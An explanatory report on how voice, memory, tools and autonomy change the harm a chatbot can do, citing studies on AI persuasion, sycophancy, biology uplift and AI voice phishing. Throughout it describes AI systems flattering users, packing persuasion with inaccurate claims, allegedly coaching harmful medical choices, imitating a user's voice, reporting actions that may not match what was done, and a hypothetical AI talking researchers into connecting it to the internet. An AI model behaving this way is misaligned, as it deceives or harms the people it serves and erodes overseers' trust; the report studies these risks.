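# Which added capabilities make a chatbot dangerous: speech, memory, tools and autonomy

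## What changes when a chatbot is given a new capability?

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Current chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are neural networks that developers train on very large collections of text until they can continue almost any passage plausibly. The simplest chatbots take in typed text and return typed text. Since 2023, developers have given the same kind of model a voice, a memory that lasts between conversations, tools that act on other software, and permission to work unsupervised for long stretches. Safety researchers and regulators want to know how much each addition changes the harm that the same model can do. Answering that question requires more precise terms, because "the chatbot" in everyday speech can mean several different things.

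### The parts of a text chatbot

A chatbot is built around a base model, the trained language model without any added tools, memory or instructions. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection in its network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of general-purpose AI, describes two main stages of training. Pre-training exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. Post-training then adjusts the model for use, partly by rewarding outputs that people prefer, and developers teach it to refuse harmful requests at this stage. The review uses "base model" only for the product of pre-training. This report also includes post-training in the term, so a base model may already refuse many requests. The weights normally stay fixed after training, so an ordinary conversation does not change them.

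*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a user interface or content filters, to form an application people can use. In its example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing, web access and links to other applications.

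Without the web access and the links, the system is a text chatbot. Its software places the developer's written instructions before the user's messages. It also supplies the conversation so far, because the model keeps nothing from one reply to the next and appears to remember earlier messages only by reading them again. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. Every new message goes to the model with the earlier messages attached, so the text the model has to process grows as the conversation does.

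The remaining part is the person, who reads each reply and decides whether to ignore it, check it, change it or act on it. Until she acts, nothing outside the conversation has changed. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) lists the outside impact of a standalone language model as textual only. Text can still do harm, but only through the person who reads it.

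### From reply to action

A tool call is a structured piece of output that other software carries out, such as a request to send an email or run some code. The model's own part in it stays small. "The model never runs anything on its own," as Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the developer's technical guide to its Claude models, puts it. The software that does run things is the harness, which supplies the model with its instructions, context and tools and calls it again and again. The cycle goes like this:

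1. The harness sends the model its instructions, a description of each available tool, and the user's request.
2. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call. A call to an email tool, for instance, would contain an address, a subject line and the text of the message.
3. The harness carries out the call.
4. The harness adds the result to the transcript (the email went out, or the address bounced) and sends the whole transcript back to the model.
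5. The model continues from there, and the cycle repeats until it returns an ordinary message with no tool call in it.

In the agent loop, a model in a harness chooses and takes a series of actions towards a goal. A model working this way is called an agent, and its autonomy is how much it does between human decisions. Researchers often grade autonomy in levels. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, before control returns to the user.

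With the loop, what a system reports can also differ from what it has done. A text chatbot does nothing beyond writing its reply. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing, gives the example of an agent that ends by saying it has booked a flight. The outcome that matters is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database, which a reader can't confirm from the closing message alone.

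Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "harness" only for the loop that calls the model, handles its tool calls and determines when to stop, and "scaffolding" for the instructions, tool descriptions and output format. Anthropic treats the two words as synonyms. The broader sense, which covers both, is more useful for questions of harm because a change to the instructions can matter as much as a change to the loop.

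### Capability, affordance and propensity

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2024), by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation in London, works backwards from an AI system's effects on the world to their causes. It distinguishes three things that people usually conflate. Most people would say that a chatbot given a telephone line has a new capability, but Sharkey and colleagues would describe the change differently.

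An affordance is a resource or opportunity in a system's surroundings that lets it influence the world. Internet access, a robot arm and a code interpreter are all affordances. The number of people a system talks to also counts, because the same outputs can affect the world in more ways when they reach more people.

A capability is something the system is able to do, and here the framework distinguishes three sets of behaviours according to the surroundings one assumes:

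- *Contextual capabilities* are what the system could do right now, with the affordances it has.
- *Reachable capabilities* add whatever it could do with further affordances that it is in a position to obtain.
- *Absolute capabilities* are what it could do given any hypothetical set of affordances.

A model's contextual capabilities are a subset of its reachable capabilities, which are a subset of its absolute capabilities. A model with no internet connection may be absolutely capable of browsing the web without being contextually capable of it. Reachable capabilities include those a model can gain through its own actions. For example, GPT-4 might fail to add two six-digit numbers unaided, but if it can browse the web, it could find a calculator page, which makes the addition a reachable capability. Another example is a hypothetical, far more able system whose only contact with the world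 is a terminal that researchers type into. If it could persuade them to connect it to the internet, its reachable capabilities would be dangerously large even though its contextual ones were small.

Propensity is a system's tendency to do one thing rather than another. For harmful behaviour, it means how often the system does a harmful thing that it is able to do. GPT-3.5 usually refused to write offensive material, but users who got around its refusals showed that it could. Sharkey and colleagues expect propensity to be much harder to establish than capability. Seeing a system do something dangerous in one setting is enough to show that it can, but a claim about its tendencies needs a representative sample of all the settings it might meet.

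*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a stricter philosophical account, on which a system has a capability only if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". By that standard, a single lucky success is very weak evidence of a capability. For some harms, though, it seems right to count even one success, because an attacker who can try a thousand times needs to succeed only once.

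Researchers also disagree about where affordances end and capabilities begin. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, counts a system's components and design as affordances but executing code as a capability. It does so because a single tool can permit many different actions, so an organisation may learn less from a list of tools than from a list of what the system can do with them. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) keeps Sharkey's usage and adds permissions, which narrow an affordance that a task requires. For example, an assistant that needs email might have permission to write to only one address.

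In Sharkey's terms, most of what product announcements call new capabilities are new affordances. The framework's central claim is that adding affordances leaves a model's absolute capabilities constant while its contextual and reachable capabilities grow. For example, a model that could already write the words of a persuasive phone call can make the call once it has a phone line to speak on.

### What stays the same, and what may not

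A developer can make all four additions without touching the weights.

For speech, one program can turn a caller's words into text and another can read the model's reply aloud. The model already rereads the current conversation, and memory extends this to past conversations. The harness saves notes to a file and gives them to the model next time. Anthropic lists memory as a tool, alongside tools for running commands and editing files. Any other tool needs a description for the model to read and code to carry out the calls.

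Autonomy can be a setting that the user changes during a conversation. Codex places a message near the start of the transcript with instructions on when the model should ask the user for permission to run a command. Bolin explains that if the user changes the approval mode partway through, Codex inserts a new message with updated instructions. The original message also describes the sandbox, which limits the files and networks a command can touch. The sandbox covers only the command tool that Codex supplies, so tools that a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

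Many scientific agents are existing models inside a specialised harness, the system built around the model. Since the weights are the same and only the harness differs, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, treat behaviour as a property of model and harness together. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a safety test for agents, describes an agentic system by its model, its harness and also its environment. An email agent moved from a test account to a company's live mail system keeps the same model and harness, but the change in environment may be what matters.

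However, a chatbot's abilities can change even when its weights do not. Sharkey and colleagues count instructions and searchable databases as parts of the AI system, and say that changing either can change the system's absolute capabilities. For example, a model with no skill at breaking into computers may gain some if its instructions include the manual for software that does it. This complicates Sharkey and colleagues' claim about affordances, because tools usually come with written directions and memory consists of text that the model will read. Adding either can therefore make a system more capable as well as better connected. Propensity may also shift, because a harness can put a request under different instructions, surround it with other material or spread it over several steps, and Lee and colleagues note that refusals are sensitive to how a request arrives.

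Developers also train models for the harness they will work in. Anthropic has optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs with particular tool formats, and says that the model calls those tools more reliably than it would a custom tool that does the same job. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) reports that training can also move behaviour that a harness used to supply into the model's weights. In one of its experiments, a change of harness at first made a trained model perform worse, but after further training the new harness gave the best agent. The effect of a new capability is therefore easier to isolate when it is added to a finished model than when it comes with a new product release, which may also bring new weights.

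### A tenant and her landlord

A tenant's boiler has been broken for three weeks, and her landlord does not answer her messages. She asks an assistant for help. The assistant could take any of five forms, all running on the same model weights.

In the first case, the chatbot only exchanges text. It drafts a letter asking for a repair and a rent reduction, but gets the landlord's legal deadline wrong. The tenant looks up the rule, corrects the sentence and posts the letter.

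If the assistant is given a voice, it can phone the landlord's letting agent. It now states the same wrong deadline during the call, before the user has had any chance to read it. The employee who answers never chose to use a chatbot, but hears a fluent speaker and has to respond on the spot.

Memory makes the assistant noticeably more convenient. When she comes back months later with a question about a different flat, she doesn't have to explain her situation again. The assistant still has the landlord's name, the rent she owes and her son's asthma, which she mentioned once to show why the heating was urgent. But she can no longer be sure what information the model is using, and if it saved the wrong deadline, it will repeat the mistake in later letters.

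Next she connects her email account, and the assistant can read the landlord's replies and send its own. Until now she had to copy the text, paste it and press send, and each step gave her a chance to reconsider. If the harness shows her every message and waits for her approval, she keeps some of that chance, but less of it if she reads later messages less carefully than the first.

Finally, she tells the assistant to handle the whole problem and goes to work. Over the next two weeks, it writes to the landlord, gets quotes from two plumbers, files a complaint with the council and accepts a settlement. If it misreads something on the first day, the mistake can affect every later step. She learns the outcome from its final message, which may not match what it agreed to on her behalf.

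The additions need not come in this order, and a product can have one without the others. They do depend on each other to some extent. An assistant that is allowed to keep working unsupervised but can only produce text will produce more text, so autonomy matters mostly once the assistant has tools. The marginal risk of an addition is the risk it creates beyond what people can already do without it. Here, that means asking whether any version of the assistant exposes people to more than the tenant could have done to them with her own phone and email account. In her case the additions compare as follows.

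| Addition | What it newly allows | Human check it weakens | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | Live conversation, including with people who did not choose to use a chatbot | Reading a reply before it reaches anyone else | The user; the third party on the call |
| Memory | Use of details from earlier conversations | The user's knowledge of what the model is working from | The user; third parties she has mentioned |
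| Tools | Actions on other systems, such as sending email | The pause before a person carries out each action herself | The user; third parties who receive the results; the public, where a tool reaches shared services |
| Autonomy | A long series of actions towards a goal | Approval between one step and the next | The user, third parties and the public, depending on the tools |

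## How much harm can a chatbot do with text alone?

Long before ChatGPT existed, researchers asked whether a system would be safe if it could affect the world only through its readers. *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of the University of Oxford, examined an "oracle AI", a system that acts in the world only by answering questions. It concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. People consult an oracle to help them decide what to do, so a system far more intelligent than its readers, with goals of its own, could choose answers for their effects. Its readers would struggle to notice, because they would be asking questions they couldn't answer themselves. Sharkey and colleagues' example of a system that talks researchers into connecting it to the internet is a version of the same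 argument.

That argument concerns hypothetical systems. Experiments with the chatbots people use now have examined three more ordinary ways text could cause harm: changing people's opinions, giving them bad advice, or teaching them to do something dangerous. The added risk in each case depends on what the chatbot is compared with, which may be a human persuader, a human adviser or an internet search.

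### Influence

Until recently it was unclear whether AI could out-persuade people who are good at persuading and have a strong incentive to succeed. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. They preregistered all four experiments, publishing their plans before collecting the data.

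In the first three experiments, each participant rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was an AI or a human. They told the AI models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, to persuade by providing information. They compared each group's change in opinion with that of a control group that chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

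| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of an online survey panel | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI was still more persuasive, by 4.6 points. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

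In the fourth experiment, which used real money, 18 canvassers from a UK fundraising firm and Claude Opus 4.6 each tried to persuade participants to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The firm had previously raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

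#### Why the AI was ahead

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways to close the gap. They first gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see which of their old conversations had changed minds, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts. Their results improved by only one point, which could have been chance, and AI still led by 4.1 points.

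The second method was to limit the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. It normally replied in under a second with messages averaging 294 words, while the debaters needed about 95 seconds to write 54. With these limits, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from −1.7 to +1.6.

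The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. The unconstrained AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and the constrained version made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The constrained AI used the same models and kept people talking for about as many turns, so if the advantage had come from a better understanding of psychology or a more likeable manner, most of it should have survived in shorter messages.

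The evidence about claims is weaker than the evidence about speed and length, because the researchers did not randomly assign how many claims each persuader made. They also changed speed and length together, so we can't tell from this experiment which matters more. The chat software stopped human persuaders from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply, so a campaign worker with a file of ready answers might do better than the debaters did. Speech would slow down both sides, though a voice may persuade in ways that text does not.

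#### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again. Among those from the first three experiments who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI's nor the human persuaders' effect on donations was still detectable after four and a half months.

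A single conversation therefore has a small but measurable lasting effect. People may talk to chatbots every day, however, and researchers do not yet know whether the effects of repeated conversations build on one another or fade in the same way. The participants had also agreed to take part and were paid for their time. Few people outside a survey would spend 15 minutes discussing policy with a stranger's chatbot, which may limit mass persuasion more than any safeguard.

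#### What makes a model more persuasive

An earlier and larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), tested 19 models on 76,977 UK adults and 707 political issues to find which design choices affect persuasion. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, which suggests that the exchange itself adds to the persuasive effect.

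Post-training produced the largest gains, increasing persuasiveness by as much as 51%. In one method, the system generated at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. Instructions to the model increased persuasiveness by as much as 27%. The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which worked better than storytelling or appeals to the listener's moral values. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added only about 1.6 points, and giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average.

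With the reply-selection method, a small open model that can run on a laptop became as persuasive as GPT-4o had been in August 2024. This matters for safeguards because a company can train its own chatbot to avoid political manipulation but cannot control a model that someone else has downloaded and modified.

The AI also tended to be less accurate when it was more persuasive. Across the whole project, fact-checking rated 81% of its claims as accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the share fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims themselves don't seem to have made the AI more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but changed no more minds. The errors look more like a by-product of packing in as many claims as possible, so a system can mislead many people without anyone having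 told it to lie.

### Bad advice

The model in the persuasion experiments was told to change someone's mind, but a chatbot can also do harm by confirming what a person already thinks. Sycophancy is the tendency of language models to agree with users, flatter them or validate them too much. Most earlier research measured it as agreement with explicit statements, such as the claim that Nice is the capital of France. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a broader form they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions or self-image. This form is harder to detect because nobody can look up whether, for example, someone was right to ignore her sister's phone calls.

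The researchers gave 11 models three kinds of text: general requests for advice, descriptions of harmful actions, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In every post they chose, the forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong. The models affirmed the writer's behaviour in 51% of those posts and endorsed the harmful actions 47% of the time. Overall, they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

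Three experiments with 2,405 participants then tested how such replies affect the reader. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or one willing to disagree. After eight exchanges, the people with the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the experiments where participants imagined themselves in someone else's dispute. A warmer or more neutral tone made no significant difference, and neither did telling participants that the reply came from an AI.

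This may happen partly because the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view, according to an exploratory analysis in the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues. Participants nonetheless rated these replies as better and trusted the model more. That gives developers a reason to keep the behaviour, because they train models partly on what users prefer. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in a 2024 paper, according to Fortune (2026).

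The comparison with humans is open to criticism because strangers on a forum have no friendship to protect and may be much blunter than people giving advice face to face. In a letter to *Science*, quoted by the blog Simanaitis Says (2026), a critic named Meng pointed out that humans are often sycophantic too, and that a less agreeable chatbot might seem less empathetic. Cheng and colleagues answered in July 2026 that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a source of neutral opinion. This criticism affects the 49% figure more than the experiments, which compared two versions of AI with each other. However, the experiments measured only what people said they intended to do, and did not check whether they later apologised.

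#### Two lawsuits

More serious claims about bad advice have reached the courts. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts over months of conversation. In its first response, reported in Business Today's *Parents sue OpenAI after 16-year-old's suicide, say ChatGPT became his 'suicide coach'* (2025), OpenAI confirmed that the chat logs were authentic but said they lacked the "full context". It also said its safeguards, such as directing people to crisis helplines, work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. The company has since denied responsibility for the death.

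The second case concerns Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy who died in February 2026. Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o's alleged role in woman's death* (2026) reports that her parents sued OpenAI on 27 October 2026. They allege that ChatGPT supported her in coming off her medication without medical supervision, advised her not to tell her doctors, and explained away possible signs of seizures. OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that it involved an older version of ChatGPT and that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent help.

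OpenAI's published rules for its models treat the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text as a firm limit that users cannot override, but give less weight to the guidance against regulated medical advice. The parents argue in their lawsuit that the company could have made medical advice a firm limit too. The allegations are unproven and OpenAI has not yet answered them in court, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

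Even if the courts accept every allegation, two cases cannot show how often a chatbot causes such harm, or what would have happened without the chatbot. OpenAI says that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week. At that scale even a very rare failure would affect many people, but the figure also includes everyone who got good advice or saw a doctor sooner because of ChatGPT. Business Standard notes that the research does not prove that sycophancy caused Wan's death, though it does make the alleged mechanism more plausible. Besides the work by Cheng and colleagues, the newspaper cites an April 2026 study in *Nature*, in which models trained to sound warmer did worse on medical knowledge and endorsed false beliefs more often.

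The lawsuits are also imperfect evidence of the harm text alone can do, because ChatGPT already had a memory feature when both conversations took place. The same complication comes up again in *Gavalas v. Google*, a suit over the Gemini chatbot.

### Dangerous information

A chatbot might also supply knowledge to someone who wants to do harm. Researchers worry most about biology, because language models score well on tests of laboratory knowledge and a biological weapon could kill a very large number of people. The marginal risk depends on whether a beginner can do more with a chatbot than with a search engine.

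In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either the internet with AI tools blocked, or the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the safety classifiers that normally screen requests. Over eight weeks and up to 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together represent the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The assessors did not know who had used a chatbot.

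The trial's main measure was whether people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with chatbots did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), so the trial found no significant benefit.

This result is inconclusive. The chatbot group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. That range is compatible with chatbots making success much less likely or more than twice as likely. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the chatbot group to succeed. So few participants succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

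Other measures gave the chatbots more credit:

- In cell culture (keeping human cells alive over several rounds of growth), 68.8% of the chatbot group succeeded and 55.3% of the internet group. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance.
- The chatbot group did better at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, so its members got further even when they did not finish.
- A statistical model that combined all five tasks put the benefit at about 1.4 times the success rate on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues built this model after seeing the results, which makes it weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

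Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot. Over the eight weeks, those with chatbots came to see them as less useful, while those without became more convinced that a chatbot would have helped.

The results are very different for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions and completed coding tasks, and access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On several tests, they came close to human experts or did better, but they showed no improvement on a long-form virology test.

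The two results are compatible. Much laboratory skill is manual or visual, such as keeping a sample free of contamination or recognising a healthy cell, and is hard to teach through text. The models also often suggested the wrong genetic sequences or reagents, and a beginner could not spot these mistakes. As a result, although the chatbot group submitted its first orders for materials sooner, it was no more likely to order the right ones.

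The trial's models are now more than a year old, and the newest, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, became available only partway through the eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial is good evidence that the models' high scores on biology tests did not translate into practical ability for most beginners in the summer of 2025. It is much weaker evidence of what a more skilled person could do with the models of late 2026.

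### Is the reader a reliable check?

The natural reply to the argument about oracles is that readers can catch a bad answer before acting on it, as the tenant did when she corrected the legal deadline in her letter. How much this protects them depends on how often they notice errors.

Participants in the persuasion experiments mostly did not notice when the chatbot made inaccurate claims. Hackenburg and colleagues asked them whether the chatbot had lied or made things up, and compared their answers with the share of its claims that were inaccurate. The correlation was 0.05, which is close to zero. People also felt they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims, just as they did from accurate ones. These participants were in a short, paid conversation and had little reason to look anything up, so people making a decision that matters to them may be more careful.

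Doubt may not be enough, either. Mint, citing the *New York Times*, reports that Wan expressed concern about her plan to the chatbot at least 158 times. If that is right, she questioned the advice but took her questions back to the system that had given it. A second answer from the same chatbot is not an independent check, particularly if the chatbot tends to agree with what the user has already decided. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective.

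The tenant was better off because the correct deadline was written down somewhere else. A laboratory experiment provides a similar check, because it fails if the ingredients are wrong, however confident the instructions sounded. Readers are most reliable at catching mistakes that become obvious before they do any damage. They are less reliable on political questions and family quarrels, where a mistake may never become obvious, and in medicine, where it may become obvious too late.

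These experiments don't settle the original argument about oracles, because the models were persuasive on researchers' instructions and nobody has shown that they were pursuing goals of their own. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that a future system could influence the people auditing it. Their results make that harder to dismiss, since champion debaters with weeks to prepare could not match the AI at full speed. But an auditor can do things the participants could not, such as take a week over an answer, ask for sources or compare the answer with a different model's output. An auditor could also make the system write short messages slowly, which was enough to remove its lead over the debaters.

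The reader's judgement offers no protection against deliberate misuse, because the reader wants the harm to happen. Her lack of skill limits the damage, since she still has to do the work herself, and most of the beginners in the laboratory trial could not. This barrier is specific to text chatbots. Hong and colleagues caution that their result may not hold for models connected to tools that automate laboratory work.

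## What does a voice add?

Giving a chatbot a voice could increase the harm it does in four ways. It could impersonate a particular person. It could reach people by telephone, including those who would never open a chat window. Its arguments might be more persuasive spoken than written, and its users might become more attached to it. Each effect needs its own evidence, because a voice that fools someone's relatives may not be good at changing their political views.

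### How a chatbot speaks

A text chatbot can speak with the help of separate programs that transcribe the user's words and read the reply aloud. The language model still handles only text, so it never receives the sound of anyone's voice and does not control the voice that reads its reply.

The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4o, instead describes a single neural network that takes in any combination of text, audio, images and video, and can produce text, audio and images. The model answers a spoken remark in 320 milliseconds on average, about as quickly as a person would. Models of this kind are called speech-to-speech models.

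This design also explains why such a model can imitate voices. It continues sound much as a text model continues a passage, and the conversation so far includes the user's voice. The model can therefore reply in that voice, and the developer has to train it not to.

Software that reads a text model's replies aloud gives the model only a new affordance, in Sharkey and colleagues' terms. A speech-to-speech model also has new absolute capabilities, because its different weights let it make sounds that no text model can. The two models may differ in other ways too, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the voice.

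The newest models take turns less rigidly. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (July 2026) covers two voice models that can listen and speak at the same time. They follow pauses and interruptions, decide from moment to moment whether to respond, and pass harder work to OpenAI's other models.

### Impersonating a real person

While testing GPT-4o, OpenAI noticed rare cases in which the model began to speak in the user's voice without being asked. The web edition of OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) includes a recording in which the model exclaims "No!" and then continues in a voice similar to the tester's.

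OpenAI added two safeguards. It trained the model on examples in which the correct reply always used one of the approved voices, which actors had recorded. It also built a separate classifier that checks the voice while the model is speaking and blocks the output if it doesn't match the approved one. In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful departure from the approved voice. About 4% of its alarms in English and 5% in other languages were false, so it sometimes cut off a harmless conversation.

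A perfect score on a company's own samples does not show how well the classifier would work against a determined attacker. But the problem seems to have become easier to control since then. When testers tried to make the GPT-Live models clone voices and impersonate people, OpenAI found that the models followed its policy by default, even without the surrounding safeguards. OpenAI gives no figures for these tests.

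Restricting ChatGPT's voices has a limited effect on fraud, because criminals can use dedicated voice-cloning software instead. OpenAI had built such a tool, called Voice Engine, and considered the risks of GPT-4o's voice generation very similar. A chatbot that can clone voices therefore adds less risk than the total harm from cloned voices would suggest. It adds the ability to decide what the cloned voice says next, which a person would otherwise have to do.

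#### How much fraud uses cloned voices?

The *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, put the losses people reported from online crime in 2025 at more than $20 billion. According to the news site PPC Land, it was the first of the FBI's annual reports to count AI-related fraud separately. People mentioned AI in 22,364 complaints, with losses of more than $893 million, or about 4% of all reported losses.

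Cloned voices appear to account for only a small part of that sum, judging by the complaints. In a "distress scam", the victim hears what sounds like a relative in trouble who urgently needs money. Losses from distress scams with cloned voices came to just over $5 million, less than 1% of the AI-related total. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Businesses lost more than $30 million to schemes that used AI-written emails and voice cloning, but this figure doesn't separate the two. Older adults bore $352 million of the AI-related losses, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people.

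These figures could be wrong in either direction. Someone who never realised that a voice was synthetic would report an ordinary fraud, and the FBI says its AI figures may be too low. Another victim might blame AI for a call from a human who was good at impressions. Criminals were also pretending to be grandchildren in trouble long before they could clone a voice, and the figures don't show how much of the money they would have stolen without AI.

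#### Can people tell?

The FBI warns in the same report that AI-generated content is "becoming increasingly difficult to detect and easier to make". This is the investigators' judgement, not a measured detection rate. Complaints are a poor way to measure detection, because a person who recognises a fake and hangs up has lost nothing and has little reason to report it. A proper test would play listeners cloned and genuine recordings of the same people, preferably over a telephone line. Even that might overestimate how well people do in practice, because someone who believes her son has been in a car accident will listen less critically than a laboratory volunteer.

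Some protections work even when the listener does not recognise a fake. A relative or an employee can end the call and ring back on a number she already has. This works equally well against a cloned voice, a human impressionist and a chatbot with an ordinary voice.

### Reaching people by telephone

Most telephone fraud doesn't depend on imitating anyone in particular. The caller claims to work for a bank or an IT department, and the victim has never heard the real employee's voice. The need for labour has limited this kind of fraud, since each conversation occupies one criminal, whereas a program can send the same email to thousands of people.

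In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI could replace the human caller in voice phishing, or "vishing", in which a caller tricks someone into revealing sensitive information. They recruited 240 people online to play a secretary at a fictitious company and gave each of them some public information, such as the company's address and opening hours, and some sensitive information.

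Each participant then answered three calls from an automated system without being told that the callers were AI. Two of the calls were harmless, such as one from a courier who needed an address. In the other, the AI pretended to be someone with a plausible reason to want the chief executive's direct number, the secretary's username and password, or her social security number. The researchers randomized the order of the calls.

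They also divided the participants into four groups of 60 and gave each group a stronger warning than the last.

| What participants were told | Disclosed sensitive information |
|---|---|
| To play a secretary and act professionally | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| Also that secretaries should not give confidential information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 (58%) |
| Also which kinds of information count as sensitive | 23 of 60 (38%) |
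| Also that phone fraudsters had attacked the company before, and that employees must protect its information | 20 of 60 (33%) |

Of the 240 participants, 124 (52%) gave away the information the caller wanted. The caller obtained the chief executive's number in 49 of 80 attempts, the social security number in 40 of 80 and the password in 35 of 80. Warnings helped, but a third of the participants who received the strongest one still disclosed something.

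Of the 116 people who didn't comply, 48 offered to transfer the call to a colleague or asked the caller to email the request, rather than refusing. This ended the attempt, although many of them may never have suspected fraud. Longer calls were slightly less likely to succeed, perhaps because they gave people more time to become suspicious.

#### Did it matter that the caller was a machine?

The voices were not especially convincing. After the researchers revealed that the callers had been AI, 82% of participants said they had realised this immediately or after a few exchanges. About 35% found the voices mostly or completely artificial. Several complained that the caller replied slowly or cut them off. In a quarter of the calls, the average pause before a reply was longer than 2.1 seconds.

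If 197 people recognised an AI and 124 gave away sensitive information, at least 81 did both, a third of all participants. Some of them may have recognised the AI only in a later, harmless call, and it is easy to claim afterwards to have known all along. Still, it seems that people can give information to a caller they know is a machine. Many companies use automated phone systems legitimately, so a synthetic voice isn't in itself a sign of fraud.

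A more realistic voice may still help a caller get information. Participants who found the voice more realistic were more likely to disclose information, but the correlation was weak, and people who had just been persuaded may have rated the caller more generously afterwards. Speech-to-speech models have since removed most of the delays that participants complained about, so the 2024 results may underestimate what a newer system could do.

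#### The limits of role-play

The participants playing secretaries had nothing to lose by revealing the password. It was fictitious, no real company would suffer, and the researchers were paying them for about 15 minutes of acting. The first group was told to be professional but was not told to be careful, so participants may have thought the purpose of the exercise was to help callers. Figueiredo and colleagues say their results cannot be directly extrapolated to the real world.

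They also tested the four groups one after another instead of randomly assigning people to warning levels. Chance is unlikely to explain such a steep and regular decline, from 77% to 33%, but differences between the groups could account for part of it.

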